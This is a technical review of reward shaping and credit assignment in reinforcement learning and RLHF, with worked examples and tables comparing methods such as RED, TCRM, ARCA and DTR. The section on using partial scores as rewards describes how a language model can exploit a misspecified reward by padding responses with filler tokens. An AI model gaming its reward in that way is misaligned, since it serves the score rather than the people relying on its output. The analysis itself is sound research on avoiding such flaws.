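The potential of the last state is easy to get wrong. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one, so its potential stays in the total. Suppose lifting the cup is worth only 1. An arm that lifts it gets 1 in total, but an arm that grips the cup and waits for the time limit keeps its potential of 2, so it does better by never lifting. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that researchers very often cut training into episodes of limited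 length, which creates this problem. Grześ proposed a remedy in 2017, which is to set the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends.

### Redistribution that keeps the total

Redistribution moves reward that is already there, and Bahrpeyma warns that the shaping theorem does not automatically apply to methods that redistribute or replace a reward, so it needs a separate argument. Without discounting, a policy's expected return is the average of the trajectories' total rewards, weighted by each trajectory's probability under the policy. If redistribution leaves every trajectory's total unchanged, it therefore leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, even if it divides the reward very poorly. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove their theorem for RUDDER in the same way.

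The proof allows the reward for a step to depend on the rest of the trajectory. This is useful for methods that divide a score after the attempt is over, but the current state and action may then not be enough to predict the reward. An algorithm that predicts reward from only the current state and action can therefore have trouble finding the best policy, even though that policy hasn't changed.

In a language model, the increments that Li and colleagues use in RED are a case of potential-based shaping. If the potential is the partial score, set to 0 at the end of the response, then shaping the final score gives every token exactly its increment. The best policy is therefore the same even if the partial scores are random numbers. The plain loss doesn't constrain partial scores, but this can't change the best policy as long as a method uses them only as increments.

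Chan and colleagues also claim that their attention-based credit is potential-based shaping. They use the credit given so far as the potential, but at the end of the response this equals the whole score, not the 0 that the shaping theorem requires. Adding their term to the original reward therefore doubles every total. Doubling doesn't change which policy is best, and the mixture with β keeps the total fixed, so their conclusion is right, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

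### Discounting, truncation and normalisation

With discounting, redistributing reward can change which behaviour is best even if each trajectory's total stays the same, because moving a reward changes its weight. Suppose γ is 0.9 and two three-step trajectories have total rewards of 3 and 2.6. If both rewards arrive at the last step, their discounted values are 2.43 and 2.11, so the first trajectory is better. If a redistribution rule leaves the first trajectory's reward at the last step but moves the second's to the first step, the values become 2.43 and 2.6, and the second trajectory is better. A reward that moves k steps earlier must be multiplied by γ^k to keep its discounted value. In potential-based shaping, the γ in front of Φ(s′) makes this correction.

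The effect can be very large in long tasks. With γ at 0.99, a reward at the last of 1,000 steps is worth about 0.00004 times as much as the same reward at the first. Changing the optimum isn't always bad, though. If the designer cares about the undiscounted total, an objective that discounts a late reward to almost nothing was already a poor one, and spreading the reward out may bring the agent closer to what the designer wants. Developers of language models usually avoid the issue by setting γ to 1.

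Even when the best policy stays the same, training may not move the policy towards it. PPO with λ below 1 gives less weight to later prediction errors and relies on the critic to account for later rewards. Suppose the critic is untrained and predicts 0 everywhere, with γ at 1 and λ at 0.95. A token that leads to a reward of 3 after 50 more tokens gets credit of 3 × 0.95^50 = 0.23, while a token that leads to an immediate reward of 1 gets the full 1. Training favours the worse token until the critic learns to predict the later reward, and can do so permanently if the critic never learns it.

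Normalising rewards step by step can also change which behaviour is best. Suppose a ten-token response has a total reward of 4 and a twenty-token response has a total of 5. If the algorithm subtracts the average token reward of 0.3 from every token, the totals become 1 and −1. Dividing by a different scale at each position can also reverse the ranking. If one attempt earns rewards of (2, 0) and another earns (0, 3), halving the rewards at the second step changes the totals from 2 and 3 to 2 and 1.5. Dividing all rewards by one fixed positive number preserves the ranking. Yin and colleagues got their best results by rescaling rewards by position, so a method can perform well without guaranteeing that the best behaviour stays the same.

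A potential can also change while the agent trains, for instance because researchers keep updating the model that supplies it. Bahrpeyma cites a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds if the agent loses, on leaving a state, the same potential it gained on arriving. If arriving added 1 and an updated model subtracts 1.5 on departure, the terms no longer cancel. Algorithms that store old steps and later recompute only part of their reward can introduce this error unnoticed.

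### Using partial scores as rewards

Shaping rewards an agent for changes in potential, and it is easy to make the mistake of using the potential itself as the reward. Suppose the potential is a partial score, and a three-token response has partial scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. The increments from zero are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which add up to the final score of 1.0. If each token instead receives its partial score as a reward, the total is 2.0. If the language model then inserts ten filler tokens after the second token, with the partial score staying at 0.5 throughout and the final score unchanged, the increments still total 1.0, but the partial scores total 7.0.

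| Response | Final score | Sum of increments | Sum of partial scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tokens | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| The same with ten filler tokens | 1.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Ten filler tokens and a bad ending | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |

The filler adds 5 to the sum of partial scores and nothing to the sum of increments. With the sum of partial scores as the reward, a padded response with a bad ending beats the short good one by 6 to 2, so the best policy is to keep writing until the length limit. If the partial scores were negative, the best policy would be to stop as soon as possible. The plain preference loss doesn't determine where the zero point lies, so whether the reward favours responses that are too long or too short is partly an accident of training.

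Accurate partial scores don't remove the incentive to pad a response. If a reward model correctly predicts a final score of 4 from the first sentence onwards, each filler token adds nearly 4 to the return. A critic doesn't remove the incentive either, because it learns to predict the inflated return.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the same risk in reward functions that language models write for other agents. In tasks that can end, a bonus at every step can favour longer attempts or a delayed ending. A bonus the agent can collect only once does not accumulate, but it can still change which attempt has the higher return.

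### Penalties inside reward-model training

None of these guarantees covers a smoothness penalty or any other term in the reward model's loss. Shaping and redistribution rearrange a known reward. A penalty acts while the reward model is still learning the returns, so it can change them.

In the cup example, potential-based shaping turned (0, 0, 3) into (1, 1, 1), and a smoothness penalty would also produce (1, 1, 1) if the comparisons fixed only the total. The two rewards are the same on this segment but differ elsewhere. Suppose no clip in the training data shows the arm withdrawing, and the network happens to give that step a reward of 0.

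| Behaviour | Reward for lifting only | After potential-based shaping | Learned with a smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, grip and lift | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reach and withdraw, four times | 0 | 0 | 4 |

With the penalised reward, the best policy is to reach for the cup repeatedly and never lift it. Applying the penalty to trajectories that nobody judged could make this worse, because it would raise the reward for withdrawing towards the rewards of neighbouring steps.

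A penalty can also distort the returns of segments that people did compare. Suppose the arm can earn reward by catching a falling cup, which takes one step, or by carrying a cup carefully for ten steps. When people repeatedly compare each with an uneventful segment, they choose the catch 88% of the time and the carrying 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the returns should then be 2 and 1.

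Now add 0.1 times the sum of squared differences between neighbouring rewards to the average preference loss, and hold the reward for all other steps at 0. A catch worth a makes the reward jump up and down by a, so the sum is 2a². Careful carrying worth b makes it jump by only b/10 each way, and the sum is b²/50. The loss is smallest where

σ(a) + 0.4a = 0.88 and σ(b) + 0.004b = 0.73,

which gives a = 0.59 and b = 0.98. The reward model now ranks careful carrying above the catch, although the labels show the opposite. More labels with the same percentages wouldn't correct this, unless the developer also reduced the penalty's weight relative to the average preference loss.

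Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues apply two penalties to the correction that preferences add to a hand-written reward function. If that function ranked a pair of trajectories correctly, the penalties discourage any correction to either return. If it ranked the pair wrongly, they discourage raising the return of the preferred trajectory, so the model mostly lowers the return of the other one. This suits hand-written functions that assign too much reward. Because some functions are wrong in other ways, the researchers lower the weights of both penalties during training so that the preferences can eventually outweigh the penalties.

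TCRM's final scores also became less accurate when Nikulkov gave its added terms too much weight. It would be safer to take the final score from a model trained with the plain loss and use the regularised model's partial scores only as a potential. Errors in the partial scores would then affect how the agent learns but not which policy is best.

### What comparisons can detect

A penalty can do harm only where the comparisons leave the reward undetermined. Skalse and colleagues worked out how much remains undetermined when people compare every possible pair of options an unlimited number of times. They assume that people judge by discounted return. "Noisy" choices in the table follow the Bradley–Terry model, so how often people choose one option shows how much better it is.

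| What people compare | Choices | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments of any length | noisy | the reward for impossible steps |
| Full trajectories from the start | noisy | potential-based shaping, and the reward for steps the agent can never reach |
| Fragments of any length | noise-free | at least the overall scale, and the reward for impossible steps |
| Full trajectories from the start | noise-free | at least potential-based shaping, the overall scale, and the reward for steps the agent can never reach |

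The shaping in the table must give all starting states the same potential. Otherwise it would change how trajectories from different starts compare.

Noisy choices between full trajectories therefore determine the reward up to changes that don't affect the best policy. The reward for lifting and its shaped version predict the same choices, but they also have the same best policy, so either can be used to train an agent. The penalised reward predicts different choices, with people choosing four reaches over a lift 73% of the time. Given enough comparisons, a regulariser could only affect which of the rewards with the same best policy is learned. Noise-free choices show only the order of returns, which may not be enough to determine the best policy in environments that involve chance.

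Real datasets fall short of this ideal in two ways. A few hundred comparisons fail to rule out many harmful changes to the reward, as well as the harmless ones. Researchers also usually compare segments of equal length, so the comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless if all episodes last equally long. But if the agent can end an episode, a large positive constant makes it carry on and a large negative one makes it stop. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on segment length to future work.

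Steps that an agent can't reach in training matter if the reward model is reused in an environment where the agent can reach them. If a robot trains in a simulator without stairs, the reward model may assign an arbitrary reward to falling down them, and no comparison from the simulator would reveal it.

### If people judge decisions

So far people's choices have depended on the sum of rewards in a segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, start from a different model, in which people judge how far each action falls short of the best one available. Let V* be the value function of the best policy, and Q*(s, a) the expected return after taking action a in state s and following that policy afterwards. The optimal advantage is

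A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

which is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. The regret of a segment is minus the sum of its advantages, and the probability that a person prefers segment A to segment B is

P(A ≻ B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A)).

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a return of −2, so a model based on summed reward predicts that people choose each equally often. The steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. The steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent loses 2 points moving away and another 2 getting back. The regret model predicts that people choose the steps towards the goal 98% of the time.

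*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* introduced the regret model and found that it fitted human choices better than summed reward did. The paper also proved that unlimited choices based on regret identify the best policies, while choices based on summed reward may not. Knox and colleagues accept that regret doesn't describe people's choices in every case.

The plain preference loss fits a function of each step so that its sums predict people's choices, but that function need not be a reward. If people judge by regret, the function approximates A*. An agent that treats A* as its reward still has the same best policies, whatever the discount factor. The highest reward available in every state is 0, so no policy can collect more than 0 in total, and a policy reaches 0 only by always choosing a best action. Potential-based shaping with V* as the potential also produces A*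 on average, since the average of r + γV*(s′) over possible next states is Q*(s, a). Knox and colleagues suggest that the plain loss works so well, despite using a model of human choice that they consider wrong, because treating A* as a reward preserves the best policies.

But the learned function is only an approximation, and small errors can add up. If some loop of actions has a positive total reward, an undiscounted agent can repeat it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish the episode even where it should carry on. Knox and colleagues compared two agents in 90 small grid worlds, using preferences generated by a program. One agent always took the action with the highest learned advantage, and the other trained on the advantages as rewards. They performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the total for the best loop predicted which agent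 did better. When the compared segments included added zero-reward steps after the end of an episode, the highest advantage in each state moved closer to 0 but did not reach it.

Under the regret model, methods that divide a segment's return among its steps would have to divide its summed advantage instead. Suppose lifting the cup is worth 3, every step subtracts 0.1 and γ is 1. Reaching, gripping and lifting are each the best action at the time, so a perfect attempt has advantages of (0, 0, 0). Withdrawing from the cup wastes two steps and has an advantage of −0.2. The correct per-step values are therefore zero almost everywhere, with sharp drops at mistakes. If the third of four steps is a mistake with an advantage of −2, the advantages are (0, 0, −2, 0), but even spreading gives −0.5 to every step and penalises three correct actions. An agent that loses 0.5 for each correct step may learn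 to end the episode early. Importance weights avoid this only if they single out the mistake.

TCRM's increments fit the regret model better, because they also measure how much a choice changes the expected outcome. But they compare each token with what the models in the training data would typically have written, so a better-than-usual token gets positive credit, whereas an optimal advantage is never above zero.

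The two models of choice agree when both trajectories start in the same state, outcomes don't depend on chance, and both trajectories run to the end. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if nothing follows them, so the disagreement matters less for single answers than for short clips of a robot. It matters more in longer conversations, where an answer also affects what the user writes next. Knox and colleagues propose treating each answer in a conversation as one action and its score as an advantage. The best policy is then to give the highest-scoring answer at every turn, which is what developers already train language models to do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask for comparisons of full trajectories instead of segments, partly to reduce the damage if their model of human choice is wrong.

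## Does spreading the reward make learning faster?

Spreading the reward can be worthwhile even if it leaves the best behaviour unchanged, because an agent might learn that behaviour sooner. "Sooner" can mean a saving in any of four things:

- human labels, the comparisons that people have to make;
- experience, the steps a robot takes in its environment or the responses a language model writes;
- optimiser steps, the updates that training makes to a network's weights;
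- compute, the processing time and memory that training takes.

Learning faster can mean needing less experience, fewer optimiser steps or less time, and a method can improve on one of these while getting worse on another. SCAR's learning curves rose faster than those of ordinary PPO, for example, but each step of SCAR takes longer because it has to score many altered versions of every response. The number of optimiser steps can also differ from the amount of experience, because an algorithm can update a network several times on the same experience.

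Methods that divide the score of a finished reward model can't reduce the number of human labels needed, because the reward model has already been trained on them. Reducing that number requires changing how the reward model learns. The table shows what each study measured. A matched baseline is the plain preference loss under the same conditions. For methods that divide a finished score, it is training on the final score from the same kind of reward model.

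| Method | What the study measured | Source of the labels | Matched baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty of Brown and colleagues | performance after training | a program | no run without the penalty |
| Smoothness penalty of Crowley and colleagues | how well the reward tracked game results | demonstrations with added noise | only a plot of one game |
| Smoothness and magnitude penalties of Nayak and colleagues | success after training | people | yes |
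| ICRM | ranking accuracy with different numbers of labels | existing datasets | no, the baseline had another regulariser |
| TCRM | memory and time per PPO step | an existing dataset | yes |
| Hindsight PRIOR | labels and environment steps together | a program | yes |
| Preference Transformer | performance after training on fixed data | people | yes |
| SPW | performance with 100 and 200 labels | a program, and people on two tasks | yes |
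| Piece-by-piece rewards of Yin and colleagues | answer quality after training | existing datasets | yes |
| ABC | PPO steps | existing datasets and a sentiment classifier | yes |
| RED | reward and answer quality after training | existing datasets | yes |
| SCAR | PPO steps and computing time | existing datasets and a sentiment classifier | yes |
| S2T-RLHF | answer quality after training | an existing dataset | yes |
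| P2T | GRPO steps | checked answers and a process reward model | no, ordinary GRPO lacked the process reward model |

Half of these studies measured performance only after training, so they can show that an agent ended up better but not that it learned faster. With TCRM, Nikulkov still gave the language model a single reward at the end of each response, so the method's reductions in memory and time are not evidence about the effect of spreading the reward.

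Hindsight PRIOR provides the most direct evidence of faster learning, but it doesn't show whether the method needs fewer labels or fewer training steps. Verma and Metcalf added labels on a schedule during training. On one walking task, the reward model had 10 comparisons by step 30,000 and 20 by step 50,000. An agent that reaches a given score earlier has therefore used fewer steps and, if labels are still arriving, fewer labels. Varying the number of labels while holding the number of steps fixed would show which of the two the method reduces.

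Label savings can look large just because extra labels add little. ICRM did better on RewardBench with 40,000 comparisons than its baseline, GRM, did with 400,000. Zhou and colleagues found that GRM gained only 0.2 points from this tenfold increase, so any method slightly better than GRM would seem to save 90% of the labels. With 10,000 comparisons, when extra labels still made a large difference, ICRM was barely ahead of GRM.

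### Token scores that made training worse

Dense rewards can also slow learning down. In *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, on mathematics problems. They compared GRPO on final answers alone with five ways of adding a score for each token. The token scores came from self-distillation, in which a model learns from the predictions it makes when given extra information, and not from a reward model trained on preferences.

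For each response, another language model wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one. A copy of the trained model then calculated how probable each token of the response was after each explanation. The token's score is the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.6 after the helpful explanation and 0.3 after the wrong one scores log 2 = 0.69.

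There is a good reason to expect such a ratio to measure credit. If the two probabilities described responses that will succeed and responses that will fail, Bayes' rule would give

log [P(token | success) / P(token | failure)] = logit P(success | token) − logit P(success),

where logit p = log(p/(1 − p)). A token that raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8 would score 1.39. But reading a helpful explanation is not the same as knowing that the response will succeed. The two explanations also differ in wording and format, and these differences can change a token's probability as well.

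Nguyen and colleagues first checked whether correct solutions had higher average scores than incorrect ones. A random correct solution outscored a random incorrect one 50.5% of the time, about what chance would give. A separate language model given the same information picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so the explanations contained useful information that the token scores did not reflect.

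They then tested the trained models on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with four attempts per problem. All five token-score versions kept the ordinary reward for a correct final answer.

| Training signal | Accuracy (%) | Difference from final answers alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers alone | 64.2 | |
| Plus token scores, reduced where the model was confident | 33.9 | −30.4 (−42.9 to −17.9) |
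| Plus token scores, with extreme values clipped | 27.5 | −36.7 (−49.2 to −24.2) |
| Plus token scores, with both changes | 30.0 | −34.2 (−45.8 to −23.3) |
| Plus clipped token scores and a penalty for drifting from a reference model | 24.2 | −40.0 (−52.5 to −27.5) |
| Plus clipped token scores and a partial version of that penalty | 25.0 | −39.2 (−50.8 to −27.5) |

The models started with similar accuracy, and the table compares them after the same number of updates. The model trained on final answers kept improving, while those trained with token scores levelled off or got worse. In a separate analysis, the 10% of tokens where the model was most uncertain accounted for 57% to 71% of the total size of the token advantages. The token scores are not potential-based shaping, so adding them may have changed which behaviour training favours as well as how fast the model learned.

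The same check on the scores gave a different result in biology. With the correct answer as the extra information, Qwen3-8B's scores ranked a correct response above an incorrect one 81% to 92% of the time. After 100 training steps, its accuracy on 50 new questions had risen from 31.5% to 58.3% in one setting and from 26.3% to 54.3% in another. Nguyen and colleagues don't report a run on final answers alone for this task, so the gain doesn't show that token scores beat the ordinary method. The model, extra information and training loss also differed from those in the mathematics experiment.

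Scores that can't separate correct from incorrect solutions may still rank individual tokens correctly, because their scale may differ at each point in the text. Nguyen and colleagues argue that such scores can't be ranking tokens correctly, which is too strong. Suppose a correct solution starts with a 50% chance of success, drops to 40% and then succeeds, while an incorrect one starts at 50%, rises to 60% and then fails. The true credits are −0.1 and +0.6 for the correct solution, and +0.1 and −0.6 for the incorrect one. If the scores are ten times too large at the first token, they still rank the tokens there correctly, but the incorrect solution gets the higher total, +0.4 against −0.4. A result near chance is therefore a serious warning that the scores rank tokens incorrectly, but it doesn't prove that they do.

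A developer could apply the same check to a reward model trained on preferences. On larger models, TCRM's partial scores would probably pass it, while those of ordinary reward models would often fail. Passing wouldn't by itself show that training on the scores helps.

### Weights that concentrate on a few tokens

Some methods multiply a response's advantage by a weight for each token, giving larger weights to tokens that seem important. They may judge importance by how improbable the token was, how much it reduced the model's uncertainty about what follows, or how far the model's probability for it has moved since training began. Lafuente-Mercado (2026) argues in *ARCA* that these measures may work poorly when developers train only a LoRA adapter, because the adapter changes the model's output so little that they mostly reflect the original model. Once rescaled to add up to 1, the weights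 may become almost equal or fall on a handful of tokens.

ARCA instead measures how much the adapter changes the model's internal representation at each token. If h is the representation in the last layer, the weight is proportional to

‖h with the adapter − h without it‖.

Lafuente-Mercado tested the methods with GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 200 held-out mathematics problems. The effective share of tokens is 1/(T Σₜ wₜ²), where T is the number of tokens and wₜ is the weight of token t. It is 1 when all weights are equal and 1/T when one token has all the weight.

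| Token weights | Effective share of tokens | Accuracy (%) | Solved in four attempts (%) | Average reward during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.000 | 62.0 | 67.5 | 0.362 |
| Improbable tokens | 0.052 | 52.0 | 65.0 | 0.326 |
| Reduced uncertainty | 0.073 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 0.367 |
| Changed probability | 0.055 | 56.5 | 67.0 | 0.351 |
| ARCA | 0.334 | 59.0 | 68.0 | 0.353 |

In a response of 500 tokens, an effective share of 0.052 corresponds to about 26 tokens. ARCA spread the weight more widely, but equal weights still gave the highest accuracy. Only the weights based on reduced uncertainty beat equal weights on average reward during training, which partly reflects learning speed, and they did so by 0.005. Each method had one run, and the standard error of each accuracy is about 3.5 points, so most of the differences could be due to chance.

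The experiment confirms that the weights were concentrated, but it doesn't show that LoRA was the cause, because it included no run that trained the whole model. Most tokens are easy to predict in any good language model, so weights based on improbability would probably be concentrated without an adapter too. ARCA's own weights show where the adapter changed the model, which may not be where the response succeeded or failed.

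Weighting the advantage also differs from dividing a reward. Nguyen and colleagues show that positive weights can change the expected update even if they average 1. Suppose two tokens matter equally and their weights change from 1 each to 1.9 and 0.1. Training then changes the second token's probability at a tenth of the original rate, although its contribution is the same. RED's increments don't change the expected update when γ and λ are both 1, because they only subtract a term that depends on the text so far.

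### Misplaced reward in a fixed dataset

Robots often have to learn from recorded attempts, an approach called offline reinforcement learning, because trial and error would be slow or dangerous. If the reward model overestimates some behaviour, the agent can't discover the error by trying it, and people can't correct the model because they never see the new behaviour. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this problem in Pong by asking for fresh comparisons as the agent changed, but that isn't possible offline.

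An offline agent can improve on its data by joining parts of different trajectories, which researchers call stitching. For example, it can combine a good reach from one recording with a good lift from another. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example to show how misplaced reward can make the agent join the wrong parts. In the example, an agent starts in state 1 or 2, passes through state 3 or 4, and ends in state 5 or 6.

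| Path | In the dataset? | True rewards | True return | Learned rewards | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 → 5 | yes | 2, 2 | 4 | 2, 2 | 4 |
| 1 → 4 → 6 | yes | 1, 1 | 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 → 4 → 5 | yes | 2.5, 2 | 4.5 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| 2 → 4 → 6 | yes | 2.5, 1 | 3.5 | 2, 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 → 4 → 5 | no | 1, 2 | 3 | 1.5, 3 | 4.5 |

The learned rewards rank all four recorded paths correctly, so they agree with every comparison between complete recorded paths. But from state 1, an agent that maximises the learned return chooses 1 → 4 → 5, whose true return is 3, over 1 → 3 → 5, whose true return is 4. The errors of +0.5 and +1 add up on the stitched path 1 → 4 → 5, whereas the errors of −0.5 and +1 partly cancel on the recorded path 2 → 4 → 5.

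Each step of the bad path occurs in some recording, so the caution that offline algorithms usually apply to actions that are rare in the data wouldn't help here. Moving reward between steps would have been harmless if the model had subtracted the same amount from every step into state 4 and added it to every step out. This kind of change, called potential-based shaping, would have left the stitched return at 3.

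Tu and colleagues keep the plain preference loss and change how the policy learns. Their method, DTR, starts from a Decision Transformer, a network that learns to imitate recorded actions given the state and the return still to come. The user sets that return high to get good behaviour. From state 1, the network would choose the better of the recorded paths 1 → 3 → 5 and 1 → 4 → 6, so it would avoid the bad join.

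Pure imitation also misses good joins, so DTR adds a second term to the loss:

L = L_imitation − λQ,

where Q is the learned estimate of the return after the policy's action. The weight λ increases steadily during training. The policy first learns to follow good recorded trajectories and only later gets more freedom to combine them.

DTR also rescales the rewards. Tu and colleagues found that their reward models gave almost the same reward to every step, much as Gao and colleagues did on the box-closing task. Enlarging the differences between steps gives the agent a clearer signal but also enlarges the reward models' errors. Tu and colleagues therefore train several reward models, normalise each model's rewards separately and average the results.

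At test time, the Decision Transformer needs the remaining return as an input at each step. DTR calculates it by subtracting an equal share of the target return after each step, rather than the reward model's prediction, so here it assumes that every step earns equal credit.

Tu and colleagues tested DTR with labels from crowdworkers and five random seeds. Scores are on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

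| Method | Locomotion, nine datasets | Simulated hand, six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary offline learning (IQL) | 73.3 | 38.1 |
| Decision Transformer alone | 67.5 | 41.3 |
| Earlier combination with Q-values (QT) | 78.3 | 41.1 |
| DTR | 82.9 | 49.1 |

The results support combining imitation with learned values, but they don't support avoiding stitching altogether, since the Decision Transformer alone did worse than ordinary offline learning on locomotion. DTR leads QT by 4.6 points on locomotion. The standard error of this difference, estimated from the spread between seeds, is about one point, so the lead is unlikely to be due to the choice of seeds. About three quarters of the lead comes from three of the nine datasets. Tu and colleagues copied the IQL locomotion scores from an earlier benchmark, so the comparison with IQL is less closely matched.

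Removing the increasing weight lowered DTR's locomotion average to 79.6, and removing the normalisation lowered it to 80.3. With true rewards instead of learned ones, normalisation made performance clearly worse, so it seems to help mainly by compensating for flat and noisy rewards. The DTR experiments did not measure how often agents made bad joins, so the link between the toy example and the gain is untested.

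They also prove an upper limit on how much worse a policy can be than the best one. One part of this limit shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories in the preference data, so halving that part takes four times as many trajectories. Extra unlabelled recordings reduce only the other part. The theorem assumes an algorithm that plans for the least favourable reward model consistent with the labels. DTR doesn't do this, so the theorem is more a motivation for the method than a guarantee.

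### Other ways to save labels

A reward model can learn from fewer labels without any rule about which steps deserve reward. PEBBLE, which Hindsight PRIOR builds on, does this mainly by making better use of past experience. Each time the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the reward for every stored step. If the model used to give a reward of 3 for reaching a cup and now gives 1, old attempts at reaching also get 1, and the agent can keep learning from them. Without this relabelling, the agent would have to discard old experience or learn from outdated rewards.

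PEBBLE also lets the agent explore before anyone compares its behaviour. In the tests by Verma and Metcalf, the agent acted randomly for 1,000 steps and then spent 9,000 steps seeking unfamiliar states. This means the first comparisons can cover varied behaviour instead of near-identical failures, which makes each label more useful.

If the reward model is confident enough about which of two unlabelled segments a person would prefer, SURF adds the model's prediction to the training data as a pseudo-label. These pseudo-labels can repeat a mistake in credit assignment. Under the early reward from the cup example, an arm that only reaches the cup gets 3 and an arm that lifts a cup already in its gripper gets 0. The model then predicts with 95% confidence that people prefer the reach. If that passes the threshold, SURF adds the wrong label to the training data.

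SURF also trims labelled segments at random and assumes that the preference stays the same. This may spread reward as a side effect. If trimming removes the lift from a preferred segment, a late reward of (0, 0, 3) gives the remaining steps no reward, so the model can fit the label only by giving some reward to reaching or gripping. The assumption fails when people preferred the segment only because of the lift.

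REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics) teaches the reward network how the environment works by training it to predict a representation of the next state from the current state and action. This training needs no human labels. The network then learns the reward from the same internal features. If two ways of gripping a cup have similar consequences, a label about one should also help the network estimate the reward for the other. REED doesn't specify how to divide a segment's return among its steps.

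Verma and Metcalf did not include REED in their main comparison. They tested a related loss that gives states similar representations if they lead to similar rewards and similar next states, but it brought only a marginal gain over PEBBLE. Combining Hindsight PRIOR with SURF beat SURF alone but brought no real gain over Hindsight PRIOR alone. Hindsight PRIOR and SURF may be correcting some of the same errors, in which case a developer can't expect to add their label savings together.

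### Problems with the comparisons

Programs that stand in for people differ in the mistakes they make. Verma and Metcalf's program normally chose the segment with the higher hand-written reward, even if the difference was tiny. Brown and colleagues' program chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, so its error rate depended on the units of the reward. It picked the better segment 52% of the time when the difference was 0.1, and was almost never wrong when the difference was 10. Neither program simulates the errors people make when they get tired or change their criteria.

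Four of the studies, by Nayak, Kim, Gao, Tu and their colleagues, used labels that people gave for the robot tasks themselves. Only Tu and colleagues varied the number of human labels, using subsets of 2,000 comparisons. Their method, DTR, still performed well with fewer labels, but its reward models had no regulariser. The claim that a regulariser reduces the number of comparisons people must make therefore rests mostly on labels generated by programs.

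Modest gains are hard to detect with few runs. If scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 points across seeds and each method has five runs, the standard error of the difference between methods is 6.3 points, so a 10-point gain is only 1.6 standard errors. Averaging over many tasks helps, but the seeds usually share the same human labels, so variation between seeds doesn't measure how much the result would change with different raters.

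Choosing a penalty's weight after seeing the results exaggerates its benefit. Nikulkov reports halfway accuracies of 51.1% and 53.4% for the plain loss on Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that repeated runs can differ by a couple of points. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of eight equally good settings will look about 2.8 points better than it is. Tuning can't explain TCRM's gain of more than 30 points on this model, but many gains in policy performance are only a few points.

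Tuning the penalty weight requires extra labels when the labels depend on the agent's behaviour. If a developer tries five weights and each run needs 1,000 new comparisons, the search uses 5,000. If the tuned method then needs 500 comparisons per run instead of the 1,000 needed with the plain loss, the developer would have to train many more agents with the same setting to save as many labels as the search used.

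Many of the language model studies also rely on another model to judge the results. A reward model judged ICRM's near-tie after DPO, and TCRM's tie in PPO was judged by a language model whose choice changed with the order of the answers in 22.8% of cases. Several learning curves plot the reward that the agent was trained to maximise, so a steeper curve shows that the agent optimised the reward model faster, including its mistakes. That may be why RED's lead over PPO was less consistent when GPT-4 judged the answers.

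When other groups tested these methods, the gains often shrank or disappeared, as Li and colleagues found for ABC and Gao and colleagues for the Preference Transformer. Tu and colleagues also found simpler reward models more stable than transformers on their human labels. Gao and colleagues came closest to replicating Hindsight PRIOR when they tested its squared-error term, but they used different weights and a fixed dataset. All of these groups were proposing their own methods, and may have put more effort into tuning those than the baselines.
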